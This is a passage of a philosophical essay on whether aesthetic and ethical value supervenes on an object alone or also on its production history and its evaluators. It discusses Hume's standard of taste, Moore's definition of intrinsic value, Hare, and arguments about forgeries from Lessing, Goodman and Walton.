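# Whether value depends only on the thing judged, or also on its history and its judges

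## What it means for value to depend on something

Philosophers have long asked what the beauty of a painting, the wrongness of an action or the goodness of a person depends on. Some hold that a thing's value depends only on what it is like in itself. Others think value also depends on the thing's past, including who made it, when, how and with what intention, and still others think it also depends on the people who respond to the thing. The dispute arises in both aesthetics and ethics, and philosophers often approach it by comparing two things that are exactly alike in themselves and asking whether one could still be better.

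The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The two canvases have the same size, weight, colours and shapes, and they look the same in the same light. But El Greco painted only one of them, and the other would sell for much less at Sotheby's. Perhaps the copy is as beautiful as the original, but philosophers disagree about this.

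If the two canvases differ in value, the difference must come from their relations to other things, not from the pigment. An *intrinsic property* is one that a thing has in itself, whatever else exists or has happened; a *relational property* is one that it has through its relation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of the first and weight as an example of the second. In an example from *Intrinsic and extrinsic properties*, a person who is put on the moon changes in weight but not in mass. The distinction is easier to grasp than to define, and it may combine several related distinctions, but it is easy to apply to the two canvases. The arrangement of pigment is intrinsic, while having been painted by El Greco and having admirers are relational.

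### The forms of supervenience

Philosophers usually state claims of this kind using the word *supervenience*. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B, called the *base*, when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on its microphysical properties, because nobody could rearrange the colours and leave every molecule where it was. The dispute is over whether the painting's beauty also supervenes on those properties. From here on, A will always be the *evaluative properties*, such as being good, beautiful, graceful or wrong.

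The "can" in the definition means that the claim covers possible paintings as well as actual ones. It would not be enough that no two exactly similar paintings had ever differed in beauty. R. M. Hare made the point about goodness in 1952, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*. He wrote that nobody can call St Francis a good man and also maintain that another man, in the same circumstances and with the same behaviour, might have differed from him only in not being good. Hare holds fixed the man's circumstances as well as his conduct, so his base includes more than the man himself.

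Three forms of the claim need separating, and for this philosophers use *possible worlds*, that is, complete ways that things might have been. Write x ≈B y for "x and y share all their B-properties", taking each thing as it is in its own world. *Weak* supervenience compares things within a single world:

∀w ∀x∈w ∀y∈w (x ≈B y → x ≈A y)

*Strong* supervenience compares them across worlds as well:

∀w₁ ∀w₂ ∀x∈w₁ ∀y∈w₂ (x ≈B y → x ≈A y)

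*Global* supervenience compares whole worlds, so that two worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties must have the same overall pattern of A-properties:

∀w₁ ∀w₂ (w₁ ≈B w₂ → w₁ ≈A w₂)

Suppose that the base contains only intrinsic physical properties. Weak supervenience then implies that the forged *Toledo* is no less beautiful than the original in the same world. But it allows another world where the same arrangement of paint is ugly, so long as every canvas with that arrangement is ugly there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, weak supervenience likewise allows the right act to be always the one that maximises happiness in some worlds, and always the one that satisfies Kant's categorical imperative in others. Strong supervenience excludes such differences between worlds. If it holds, El Greco's canvas cannot differ in beauty from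 a molecular duplicate in a world where El Greco never lived, or where nobody has eyes.

That last consequence may seem hard to accept, and it helps to explain a pattern in aesthetics that Roberts (2018) reports in *Why believe in normative supervenience?* Writers on aesthetic supervenience often don't specify whether they mean the weak or the strong form, but the strong form becomes attractive once the base includes relational properties and human sensibilities. A world whose people have different eyes then has a different base.

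Global supervenience is less restrictive than strong supervenience, as Paull and Sider showed in 1992 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They defined a property M that a thing has exactly when it has the property P and something else has the property Q. To apply the case to paintings, let P be El Greco's exact arrangement of pigment and Q the capacity for taste, and suppose that M is beauty. A canvas that shares its world with one creature of taste is then beautiful, but a duplicate alone in its world is not. The two canvases match in P and Q but differ in M, so M does not strongly supervene on P and Q. It still supervenes on them globally, because the distribution of P and Q over a world determines the distribution of M. Beauty that needs an audience can therefore supervene globally on intrinsic properties, provided that these include the audience's.

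Whether the global form allows the original to be better than the copy when both exist in the same world depends on how one matches up the contents of worlds. The strictest version requires every matching that preserves base properties to preserve value too. If the base contains only intrinsic properties, swapping the two canvases preserves them all, so the canvases must be equally good. If the base also includes having El Greco as painter, the swap doesn't preserve that property, and the original may be better. Looser versions require only some suitable matching, so they allow the original to be better even when the base contains only intrinsic properties.

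All these forms of supervenience are equivalent if value and its base are both intrinsic. Mark Moyer (2008) argues for part of this result as follows. For any two things in any two worlds, some third world contains a duplicate of each. So if a pair violates strong supervenience across worlds, its duplicates violate weak supervenience within one world. Which form to defend therefore hardly matters to someone who thinks that beauty is as intrinsic as mass, but it becomes important when value or its base is relational.

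### Four candidate bases and a test

Relational properties can concern an object's past, such as having been painted by El Greco, or how certain people tend to respond to it, such as having the power to delight a Spanish audience. Besides the object itself, the base can include its *production history*, the dispositions of evaluators, both, or neither, which gives four candidates.

| Base | What must match before equal value follows | The original and the copy |
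|---|---|---|
| The object alone (the *object-only view*) | Intrinsic properties | Must be equal in value |
| The object and its production history | Also the maker, date, method and intention | May differ, since their makers differ |
| The object and its evaluators' dispositions | Intrinsic properties, and how evaluators would respond | May differ only if evaluators would respond to them differently |
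| All three | Everything above | May differ on either count |

If the base includes evaluators, the third candidate, history can affect value through what they know, even if history is not in the base. Viewers who do not know where the canvases came from cannot tell them apart and will respond to both alike, while viewers who do know may prefer El Greco's. Anyone who puts evaluators in the base therefore has to state which evaluators count and what they know.

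To choose among the four, one can hold one candidate base fixed, vary everything else, and ask whether the value could change. Brian McLaughlin named this style of argument after the "false implied supervenience thesis" that it attacks, and it is common well beyond the theory of value. Tyler Burge and Hilary Putnam, for instance, described pairs of people whose nervous systems match exactly, and argued that their thoughts still differ in content because their surroundings differ. If they were right, the content of a thought does not supervene on what is in the head. The object-only view is the corresponding internalism about value, since it holds that value supervenes on the object alone.

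A supervenience claim covers all possible pairs of things, so it can't be proved by collecting pairs with equal value, but it is refuted by one possible pair alike in the base and different in value. Such a counterexample refutes only the thesis whose base it holds fixed. If value supervenes on the object alone, it also supervenes on object and history together, because any two things alike in both are alike in object, and so in value. In general, a supervenience claim implies the claims with wider bases but not the reverse, so refuting the narrow claim does not refute the wider ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ethics observes that an argument for a narrow base is also not an argument against a wider one.

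If El Greco's canvas really is more beautiful than the copy, then the view that beauty depends only on the object is false. The view that beauty depends on both the object and its history could still be true, because the two canvases have different histories. Refuting that view would require two paintings that are physically alike and were made in the same way, but that differ in beauty and have evaluators with different dispositions. The forgery is also a poor case for deciding between history and evaluators, because informed viewers tend to respond differently to a forgery, so both factors change at once.

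The answer may also vary with the evaluative property. Two paintings with the same pigment in the same places can differ in price, and almost certainly in originality, if that counts as a merit. It does not follow that they can differ in beauty or grace.

### Covariation and explanation

To say that value supervenes on a base is only to say that things cannot differ in value without differing in the base. *Grounding*, by contrast, is an explanatory relation, in which one fact obtains in virtue of another. Every set of properties supervenes on itself, but on the usual view nothing grounds itself. Being beautiful supervenes on being not beautiful, since two things cannot differ in one respect without differing in the other, but this does not explain why a painting is beautiful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being self-identical supervenes on being an antique, because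 no two things can differ in self-identity.

If beauty supervenes on pigment alone, it also supervenes on pigment and history together, even if history contributes nothing to it. The truth of a supervenience claim with a wide base is therefore no evidence that each property in the base contributes to beauty. If the base includes every property there is, the claim becomes trivial, an objection that recurs in aesthetics. To learn whether history contributes, one has to vary only the history.

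Supervenience also applies only to things that are exactly alike in the relevant respects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who are physical duplicates except that one wears aftershave. The strong supervenience of mind on body allows one of them to be conscious and the other not. Similarly, a copy of the *Toledo* with one misplaced stroke might be nearly as good as the original or might be ruined. Actual forgeries are at best near-duplicates, so supervenience alone doesn't determine how their value compares with that of the originals.

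Benovsky, in *Aesthetic Supervenience vs Aesthetic Grounding*, argued that grounding describes the relation between aesthetic and non-aesthetic properties much better than supervenience does. Jaegwon Kim, who did much of the formal work on supervenience, came to regard it as describing patterns of covariation that may reflect some deeper dependence. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics cites his remark to explain why supervenience has lost its appeal in aesthetics. Bennett (2025), in the entry *Supervenience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports wide agreement that supervenience falls short of the determination that philosophers care about. Supervenience is still useful for refuting claims that a given base determines a thing's value. If the value can change while the base stays fixed, then the base does not fully determine it, whatever the right theory of determination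 may be.

Some philosophers doubt that the ethical supervenes on any neatly specified base. Nicholas Sturgeon did the most to show how hard it is to specify one. If the base consists of natural properties, then supernatural beings, if they are possible, might make an ethical difference without changing anything in nature. If it consists of non-ethical properties, a philosopher who identifies goodness with pleasantness may object that two situations could differ in pleasantness, and therefore in goodness, but in nothing else.

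Gideon Rosen and Anandi Hattiangadi instead question the strength of the "cannot". Both start from non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are distinct from natural ones and not reducible to them. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, supposes that utilitarianism is true and that a trolley driver may kill one person to save five. She argues that we can coherently conceive of a world with exactly the same natural facts in which he may not, and that in the case of morality, what is conceivable in this way is possible. Rosen, in *What is normative necessity* (2020), also rejects metaphysically necessary supervenience, but he keeps a weaker connection, on which the basic principles of ethics would have held whatever the non-normative facts had been. These arguments compare worlds with different moral principles, so they give no reason to think that two duplicate canvases in one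 gallery, under the same principles of value, could differ in value.

### Value and verdict

A verdict is somebody's judgement about what a thing is worth, and it can depend on factors that don't affect the worth. Visitors may admire the forged *Toledo* when the label names El Greco, and admire it less once the label is corrected. Their verdict changes because their beliefs about the painting's history change, while the canvas and its actual history stay the same. If a thief replaces the original with the copy overnight, the painting on the wall has a different history, but the next morning's visitors judge it as they would have judged the original. If history matters to beauty, the gallery has lost something that no visitor notices.

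In 1988, James Klagge distinguished *ontological* supervenience, which concerns properties, from *ascriptive* supervenience, which concerns judgements. The ascriptive claim is that anyone who treats two cases as ethically different while believing them alike in every base respect makes a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake might be a false judgement, an unjustified one, a misuse of words or a moral failing. One can accept the ascriptive claim without believing in ethical properties.

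The principle requires us to rank two paintings equally if they have the same base properties, but it doesn't settle which properties belong in the base. A visitor who ranks El Greco's canvas above the copy because of their labels believes that the two have different makers. She violates the principle only if a painting's maker is not part of the base, which is the question in dispute.

The distinction also holds for those who think value depends on evaluators. On their view, value depends on how certain evaluators would respond under certain conditions, and a tired or misinformed visitor may respond differently. If every actual response counted, regardless of who gave it or what state they were in, no judge could be wrong about a painting.

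## Hume's judges and Moore's test of exact likeness, 1757 to 1922

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to show that value could depend on people's responses without every response being equally good. He set two common-sense views against each other. The first is that a feeling can't be mistaken. Only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different sentiments about one poem may all be right. On this view, "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", and arguing about it is as fruitless as arguing about whether a dish is really sweet or bitter. The second is that some preferences are absurd. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton seemed to Hume as wrong as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

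Hume attributes the first thought to "a species of philosophy", but he keeps its central claim. Later in the essay he writes in his own voice that beauty and deformity belong entirely to sentiment, even more than sweet and bitter do. He rejects the inference that all sentiments have equal authority. He thinks human minds share a structure that makes some forms and qualities tend to please and others tend to displease. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes in government, religion and language. When a fine work leaves someone cold, Hume looks for the fault in the person or the circumstances. We don't rely on a man with a fever to judge flavours, or a man with jaundice to judge colours. We call the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if we believe colour exists only in the senses.

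### The five qualifications

Hume illustrates good taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The others laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen have what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to perceive every ingredient in a mixture, however faint.

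Delicacy is one of five qualities that Hume requires in a true judge. The judge also needs practice in the art concerned, because an unfamiliar kind of work produces only a confused feeling at first. He must have compared works of different merit, since someone who has seen only coarse daubs will admire their bright colours. He must be free from prejudice, including friendship or enmity towards the author. Finally, he needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are general virtues of the mind that taste often needs. Few people have all five qualities, and Hume says the joint verdict of those who do is the true standard of taste and beauty.

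Even qualified judges will sometimes disagree. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard could decide between these preferences. He calls such differences blameless and traces them to temperament and the customs of one's era and country. He expects them to affect how strongly we approve of a work, but not to erase the distinction between good work and bad.

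Hume's demand that the critic be free from prejudice also brings some history into the judgement. He tells the critic to consider nothing but the object before him, but adds that an orator addresses a particular audience, and that a critic from another age or nation must put himself in that audience's place. The critic must also keep in mind the work's purpose, which is persuasion in oratory and instruction in historical writing. If two orators in different countries happened to give the same speech word for word, Hume's critic would have to take up a different standpoint for each, and might reasonably admire one more than the other. The critic should make allowances for ruffs, farthingales and pagan theology, but if a poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it, Hume counts that as a real deformity and refuses to adjust his own moral sentiments to suit the poet's age.

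### Whether the critics make a work good

When Hume calls the critics' joint verdict the standard, he could mean that their approval makes a work beautiful, or that it is the best evidence of beauty. The story of the wine favours the second reading. The key and its leather thong were in the hogshead before anyone tasted the wine, and Hume says that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied it. But the key and thong explain only why the wine tasted of iron and leather. They don't show that such a taste makes a wine worse, and for that Hume needs a way to tell merits from faults.

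Peter Kivy stated the resulting worry as a circle. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualifications, and the critics with the five qualifications are those who approve good works. Jeffrey Wieand replied that such a circle would affect only our ability to identify the critics. Their verdicts might still "make it the case" that some things are beautiful, even if nobody could tell who the critics were. Windsor objects that we would then have no reason to believe that a standard existed.

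Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. Some works have pleased people in many ages and nations, and this general approval lets us identify them without first deciding who the experts are. From these works we can generalise about which qualities please and which do not, and Hume calls these generalisations the rules of art. Someone who notices the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others has a delicate taste, and can then assess works that have no long record of approval. Windsor gives the example of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's receding hand is too large. A visitor who sees this has found a blemish that others miss, and many such findings would be evidence of a finer taste. Windsor acknowledges that the test of time is fallible, because Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and critics rediscovered him only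 in the early twentieth.

If Windsor is right, Hume's judges are "tailor-made measuring devices of beauty and deformity", which detect that a work is good but do not make it so. They detect the work's fitness to please minds like ours, which depends on those minds as well as on the work. If human minds had a different structure, the same poem might fail to please the best judges even though they had missed nothing. In the terms used above, Hume's base therefore includes the dispositions of evaluators, specifically the human constitution that good judges have in good order.

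Some commentators would reject even this limited sense in which judges detect beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Savile, Mothersill and Levinson attribute to Hume the view that beauty is a disposition to produce a certain sentiment, but it doubts that he held it. Brittleness is a disposition of this kind, since a vase can be brittle even if nobody ever breaks it, and the claim that it is brittle is true or false. But Hume denied that judgements of taste are true or false, and that we can infer a thing's beauty before feeling the sentiment. In some of his other writings, he seems to identify beauty with the sentiment itself. The two interpretations differ over whether a poem that nobody has read can be beautiful, but both make beauty depend on human responses. Hume's comparison with colours in daylight supports the dispositional interpretation,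 at least for this essay.

Hume says that whether a particular person has good sense or a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which seems right, at least for good sense. A deeper difficulty is explaining why these five qualities are the ones a judge should have. Hume answers that everyone agrees on their value. Windsor doubts this, because some dance music may be best appreciated when intoxication has disordered the listener's good sense, and the critic Clement Greenberg avoided studying a painting at length before reaching his verdict. If people disagree about which qualities a judge should have, they may also disagree about whose joint verdict is the standard, and Hume can't appeal to that verdict to settle their disagreement.

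### Objective value and intrinsic value

G. E. Moore argued that anyone who makes beauty depend on human minds in this way has denied that it is an intrinsic kind of value. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, uses "subjective" broadly. On a subjective view, to call a thing beautiful is merely to assert that some person or class of people has a certain feeling towards it, or would have it under certain circumstances. Because the definition includes feelings people would have, it covers the dispositional interpretation of Hume. It does not cover theories on which a verdict expresses a feeling without asserting anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore seems not to have known of such theories in his early writings, and he encountered C. L. Stevenson's version only late in life.

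Moore first distinguishes objective value from intrinsic value. Suppose that calling one type of human being, A, "better" than another, B, means only that A is better fitted to survive. Whether A is better is then an objective matter, because it doesn't depend on what anyone feels about A or B. But in another climate, or under other laws of nature, B might be better fitted to survive, and therefore better, even though neither type had changed in itself. So value on this theory is objective but not intrinsic. Moore thinks that any intrinsic kind of value, however, must be objective.

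The example shows that the two notions differ. Moore also concludes that people who insist that goodness is objective are really concerned that it be intrinsic, since he says they would object to the evolutionary theory as strongly as to a subjective one. This conclusion is less secure, because they might object to the evolutionary theory for another reason. Moore had argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we can know that something is highly evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Someone persuaded by that argument would reject the evolutionary definition for getting the meaning of "good" wrong, whether or not goodness depends on a thing's surroundings.

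### The definition

A kind of value is intrinsic, on Moore's definition, if whether a thing has it, and to what degree, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He divides this into two claims. The first is that one and the same thing must have the value to the same degree at all times and in all circumstances. The second is that anything exactly like it must also have the value to that degree, again in all circumstances. If V(x, w) is the degree of value that x has in world w, and x ≈I y means that x and y are exactly alike in themselves, the claims are:

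Same thing: ∀w₁ ∀w₂ (V(x, w₁) = V(x, w₂)), for any worlds that contain x

Exact likeness: ∀w₁ ∀w₂ ∀x∈w₁ ∀y∈w₂ (x ≈I y → V(x, w₁) = V(y, w₂))

Moore's claim about exact likeness is the strictest form of the view that value depends only on the thing judged. It is the claim that degrees of value strongly supervene on intrinsic properties, though Moore made it long before philosophers used "supervene" in this sense.

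For Moore, two patches of colour can be "exactly alike" even though they are separate patches with different parts, because a merely numerical difference doesn't count. A difference in degree does count, so a loud sound and a soft one are not exactly alike even if they have the same quality. A yellow circle with a red spot also differs from one with a blue spot, and Moore prefers to call this a difference in the quality of a part. Two things can differ in intrinsic value if they differ in quality, in degree or in the quality of a part.

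In a note, Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, raises a difficulty for Moore's claim that the same thing cannot vary in intrinsic value. If a thing could have had different intrinsic properties, its value could presumably have been different too. A canvas that fades, for instance, may lose some of its beauty. Moore says that things with different intrinsic natures cannot strictly be the same thing, which would make the faded canvas a different thing from the fresh one. Fletcher suggests that Moore may have been thinking of states of affairs, which have their intrinsic properties necessarily. Elsewhere in the volume that contains his paper, Moore says that only actual occurrences and states of things can have intrinsic value in the sense of goodness, and he excludes men and material things. The claim that matters for comparing an original with a copy is the one about exact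 likeness, which doesn't depend on how this difficulty is resolved.

### The strength of the "must"

The argument against subjective predicates depends on what Moore means by "must" when he says that an exact duplicate must have the same value. He rejects two weaker meanings because a subjective predicate could satisfy them.

One weaker meaning is that no two exactly similar things ever do differ in value. This would be true if every beautiful thing happened to be unique, because there would be no pairs to compare. A predicate such as "pleases me" would also pass this test if I was never pleased by anything that had a duplicate. Moore wants to say what a duplicate would have been worth if there had been one, and a summary of what actually happens cannot support that.

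Causal laws seem to support claims about what would have happened, so the "must" might express a causal necessity. Moore replies that there may be laws which ensure that anything exactly like a beautiful thing would arouse the same feeling in everyone who met it in a certain way. If so, arousing that feeling would pass the test in this universe, although it is plainly a subjective predicate. He therefore requires the duplicate to have the same value even in a universe with quite different causal laws. He models this requirement on a yellow patch, saying that anything exactly like it would be yellow whatever the laws and the surroundings.

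With this stronger "must" he considers three ways in which a predicate might involve feelings:

- The predicate may be that I have a certain feeling towards the thing. But an exact duplicate might exist in a universe in which I never existed.
- It may be that somebody has the feeling. But a universe could contain the duplicate and nobody who felt anything of the kind about it.
- It may be that anyone who met the thing in a certain way would have the feeling. But under other causal laws, people who met the duplicate in that way might feel something else.

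So a thing can have any of these predicates while its exact duplicate lacks it, and Moore concludes that no kind of value that consists in people's feelings is intrinsic. The third case matters most for Hume because it concerns what people would feel, whether or not anyone actually feels it. Later philosophers replied that a duplicate in any universe should be judged by how it would affect us as we actually are.

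Moore also considers an objection from philosophers who hold that no relations are purely external. He takes them to mean that any difference in a thing's relations makes a difference to its intrinsic nature. If they were right, something that pleased me could have no exact duplicate that failed to please me, and the three cases would be impossible. Moore answers that we would then know, without looking, that no patch of colour seen only by you is exactly like one seen only by me, or that a patch surrounded by a red ring is never exactly like one without a ring. Clearly we don't know this. The reply also matters for forgery, because if the doctrine he rejects were true, El Greco's canvas and the copy could not be exactly alike.

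### What the argument establishes

Moore's argument is strong, but its conclusion is conditional. If a kind of value is intrinsic, exact duplicates share it in every possible universe. Duplicates need not share the power to arouse a feeling, so a value that consists in that power is not intrinsic. A follower of Hume can accept this and conclude that because beauty depends on human sentiment, it is not intrinsic in Moore's sense. To rule this out, Moore needs the further premise that goodness and beauty *are* intrinsic. He says he believes this premise, and that many people who defend objectivity really want to assert it, but he gives no argument for it in the paper.

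Moore had offered some support nearly twenty years earlier in *Principia Ethica*, which proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a universe that contains only the thing in question and asking whether it would be good. He asked readers to compare two worlds without minds, one beautiful and one ugly, and expected them to agree that the beautiful one was better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he soon weakened the claim. Later in the same book he allowed that beauty on its own might have no value, and in *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness. These changes concerned whether unseen beauty is *good* and left open whether an unseen world could be beautiful. On that question, a follower of Hume can still reply that readers who imagine the world bring their own sentiments to it, so any preference for the mountains and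 sunsets may show only how such a world affects people like them.

*Principia* also defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. This definition mentions a response, but it needn't make beauty subjective in Moore's sense, because it concerns how good the admiration would be, not whether anyone would feel it. If the value of contemplating a painting depends only on what the contemplation and the painting are like, then contemplating an exact duplicate would be equally good in any universe, and the duplicate would be equally beautiful. So the argument of 1922 rules out theories that define value by the feelings people have or would have, but not every theory that mentions evaluators.

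Moore admits that he cannot say precisely what the unconditional "must" in his definition means ("I must confess I don't know"). It is not causal, and he can't see that it is logical either, because he finds no law of logic from which it follows that anything exactly like a beautiful thing is equally beautiful. He finds the same problem with the yellow patch, but the two cases differ in a way that weakens the analogy. If exact likeness means sharing all intrinsic properties, and yellowness is one of them, then a duplicate of a yellow patch must be yellow. Beauty, in Moore's view, depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature but is *not* itself an intrinsic property. The definition of exact likeness therefore does not guarantee that duplicates share it, and the case of yellow gives no reason to think that they must.

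Moore held that goodness depends solely on a thing's intrinsic nature and yet differs in kind from properties such as being a state of pleasure. He accepted this awkward combination because he wanted to reject two theories. The first half excludes the theory that "good" means "pleasant", which makes goodness depend on someone's being pleased. The second half excludes the theory that "good" means "is a state of pleasure", which does make goodness depend only on the intrinsic nature of the state. He could describe the difference in kind only roughly, by saying that a complete description of a thing would have to include all its intrinsic properties but could leave out its value. He thought that there might therefore be two kinds of unconditional necessity, neither of them logical. Hattiangadi's and Rosen's doubts about moral supervenience apply to this part of his view.

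### Makers and origins under the same test

Moore's argument is about feelings, but his test also excludes production history, because neither a thing's origin nor its admirers are intrinsic to it. If beauty is intrinsic in Moore's sense, the copy of the *View of Toledo* is exactly as beautiful as the original.

Fletcher shows how strict this is with a case about pleasure. One person enjoys reading Plato and another enjoys swinging on an office chair, and their pleasures have the same intensity and duration. If the pleasures differ only in their sources, Moore must say that they are equally good. He can still say that one *situation* is better, because he held that a whole may be worth more than the sum of its parts. In Fletcher's invented numbers, a pleasure worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty worth 0 might form a whole worth 10, while the same pleasure with a lower faculty forms a whole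 worth only 5. The pleasure's source is part of the whole, so it affects the value of the whole without changing the value of the pleasure. An admirer of El Greco could say something similar about the whole made up of the painter's achievement and the canvas, without claiming that the canvas itself is better than its copy.

Writers before Moore had talked as if relations could affect what is good as an end, so that a pleasure might be worse for belonging to a bad person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Moore with first raising the issue clearly. It reports that W. D. Ross accepted Moore's restriction, while A. C. Ewing thought a better theory would let intrinsic goodness depend on some relations. The disagreement was partly about words. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that philosophers customarily treated "in itself" and "for its own sake" as equivalent,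 and that some later distinguished what is valuable for its own sake from what is valuable because of its intrinsic nature alone.

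## Perfect copies and the categories of art, 1952 to 1981

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare approached the question of exact likeness through the way people use the word "good". He imagined two pictures, P and Q, hanging side by side in a gallery. The same artist painted both at about the same time, and one is a replica of the other, though nobody knows which. Hare held that we cannot say that P is exactly like Q in every respect except that P is a good picture and Q is not. Listeners would ask what makes one good and the other not, and if the speaker dismissed the question, they would think that something had gone wrong with his use of "good". Franzén quotes the passage in full in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*.

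Hare thought we can say that two pictures are alike except that one is signed, but not that they are alike except that one is good. Franzén considers the objection that a signed picture must also differ from an unsigned one in some other way, at least in the microphysics of the canvas. Hare can accept this, because facts of that sort settle whether a picture is signed simply through what "signed" means. Like Moore, he thought that no non-evaluative description settles in this way whether a picture is good.

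Hare's rule requires some further difference between the pictures, but the difference need not be visible. Suppose that P is the original and Q is the replica. A collector who calls P the better picture because it is the original follows the rule, since she has named a further difference. She may be wrong about what makes pictures good, but she has not misused the word "good". Hare's example leaves out most differences of origin, because the same painter made both pictures at roughly the same time. It therefore gives little help with a *View of Toledo* that a forger painted centuries after El Greco.

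Franzén finds the same oddity in the claim that only one of two identical cocktails is tasty, or that only one of two identical stand-up performances was funny. The stand-up case raises the collector's question again. A comedian who repeats a routine word for word may get fewer laughs from people who heard it the night before, and it isn't obvious whether the second performance is less funny or only less well received. Rejecting the collector's answer requires a reason to think that a picture's origin is the wrong kind of difference.

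### The formalist case and forgery

Formalists in aesthetics offer such a reason. They hold that only a painting's look or a sonata's sound matters aesthetically. Cavedon-Taylor, in *"Categories of Art" at 50*, introduces a symposium on the paper in which Kendall Walton attacked this view in 1970. In the same symposium Madeleine Ransom divides the view, as Walton described it, into three claims:

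- Aesthetic properties are in works of art, and we see or hear them there.
- If anyone can discover these properties at all, examining the work is enough to discover them.
- The circumstances of a work's origin never help to make it mysterious, coherent or serene.

The claim about origins applies the object-only view to aesthetic properties. Moore let value depend on anything about the canvas itself, including molecules that nobody could see, while formalists let aesthetic properties depend only on what a viewer can perceive.

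If formalism is right, it should not matter aesthetically whether a painting is a forgery. In the 1930s the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren painted *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* and passed it off as a Vermeer. Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, defended its beauty. The Art and Culture Zone (2017), a blog, quotes Lessing's remark that genuineness is "another non-aesthetic standard of judgement". Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, sets out the reasoning, which he attributes to Lessing and the writer Arthur Koestler. A picture hangs in a museum for years and delights generations of visitors, until somebody reveals that it is a forgery and the museum takes it down at once. The discovery did not change anything visitors saw in the picture, so on this argument it can make no aesthetic difference.

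The discovery changes nothing on the canvas, but the same is true of any discovery. When a bank finds that a note is counterfeit, the paper stays the same, and the note was worthless all along. If a picture's origin bears on its beauty, then visitors overrated the forgery for years and learned of their mistake when it was exposed. Lessing's conclusion follows only if one already accepts the formalist claim that only perceived qualities count.

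Koestler's own example was a church in Lübeck, where the restorer Malskat had added new saints to the old wall paintings. Koestler asked whether the saints were less beautiful because Malskat had painted them. Yet he also held that the principal mark of genius is originality rather than perfection, and that once an artist has done something new, other artists are free to use it. Originality depends on what other artists have already done. Koestler could therefore agree with an admirer of El Greco that El Greco achieved more than his copyist, and disagree only about whether that achievement makes the painting more beautiful.

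Van Meegeren invented the composition of the *Emmaus* rather than copying an existing painting, so there was no Vermeer to compare it with side by side. In *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, Allesøe imagines a replica of the *Mona Lisa* replacing the original unnoticed, as in the *Toledo* swap, and thinks that even an expert on Leonardo would probably respond as before. Viewers' responses seem to depend on whether they know that the picture is a fake.

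### Goodman on learning to see

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that knowing which of two pictures is a forgery matters aesthetically even before a viewer can see any difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) treats the book as a turning point in the analytic philosophy of art. Goodman imagined a viewer who cannot tell an original from a forgery by looking at them, but knows from laboratory tests which is which. He claimed that the pictures already differ aesthetically for her. The test results are evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see. Looking at the pictures now can train her to see it, and she has reason to examine each one differently.

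Van Meegeren's career supports the claim about learning. Experts took his early forgeries for Vermeers, partly because each picture they accepted became another example of what a Vermeer could look like. After he was exposed, they could group the forgeries and compare them with the genuine paintings, which made the forgeries' shared features much easier to see. Goodman remarked that even a layman could now tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer.

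The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that Goodman seems to confuse an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically *relevant* difference. Suppose the laboratory's report leads our viewer to look harder at the second canvas, and she finds a clumsy stroke in the drawing of a hand. The stroke is the aesthetic difference. The report was relevant because it led her to look, but the forgery would have been just as clumsy if she had found the stroke without help. Her knowledge of the picture's origin served as evidence about the canvas, and a formalist has no reason to reject such evidence.

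The argument also doesn't apply when two canvases match molecule for molecule, because there is no clumsy stroke to find. According to Danto (1974), in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, Goodman denied that two works could be so alike that an educated viewer would fail to tell them apart after looking for a long time. Danto replies that such a pair is at least logically possible. That possibility alone is a problem for Goodman, because a supervenience claim covers possible pairs as well as actual ones. Even when the copy is imperfect, the argument gives no reason to expect the original to be better. A viewer who studies the two canvases for long enough might find that the forger drew the hand more skilfully.

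### Standard, variable and contra-standard features

Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) gave history a larger role than Goodman had. Walton agreed with the formalists that we perceive a work's aesthetic properties in the work itself, but he argued that examining the work is not always enough to discover them and that the work's origin is relevant to them.

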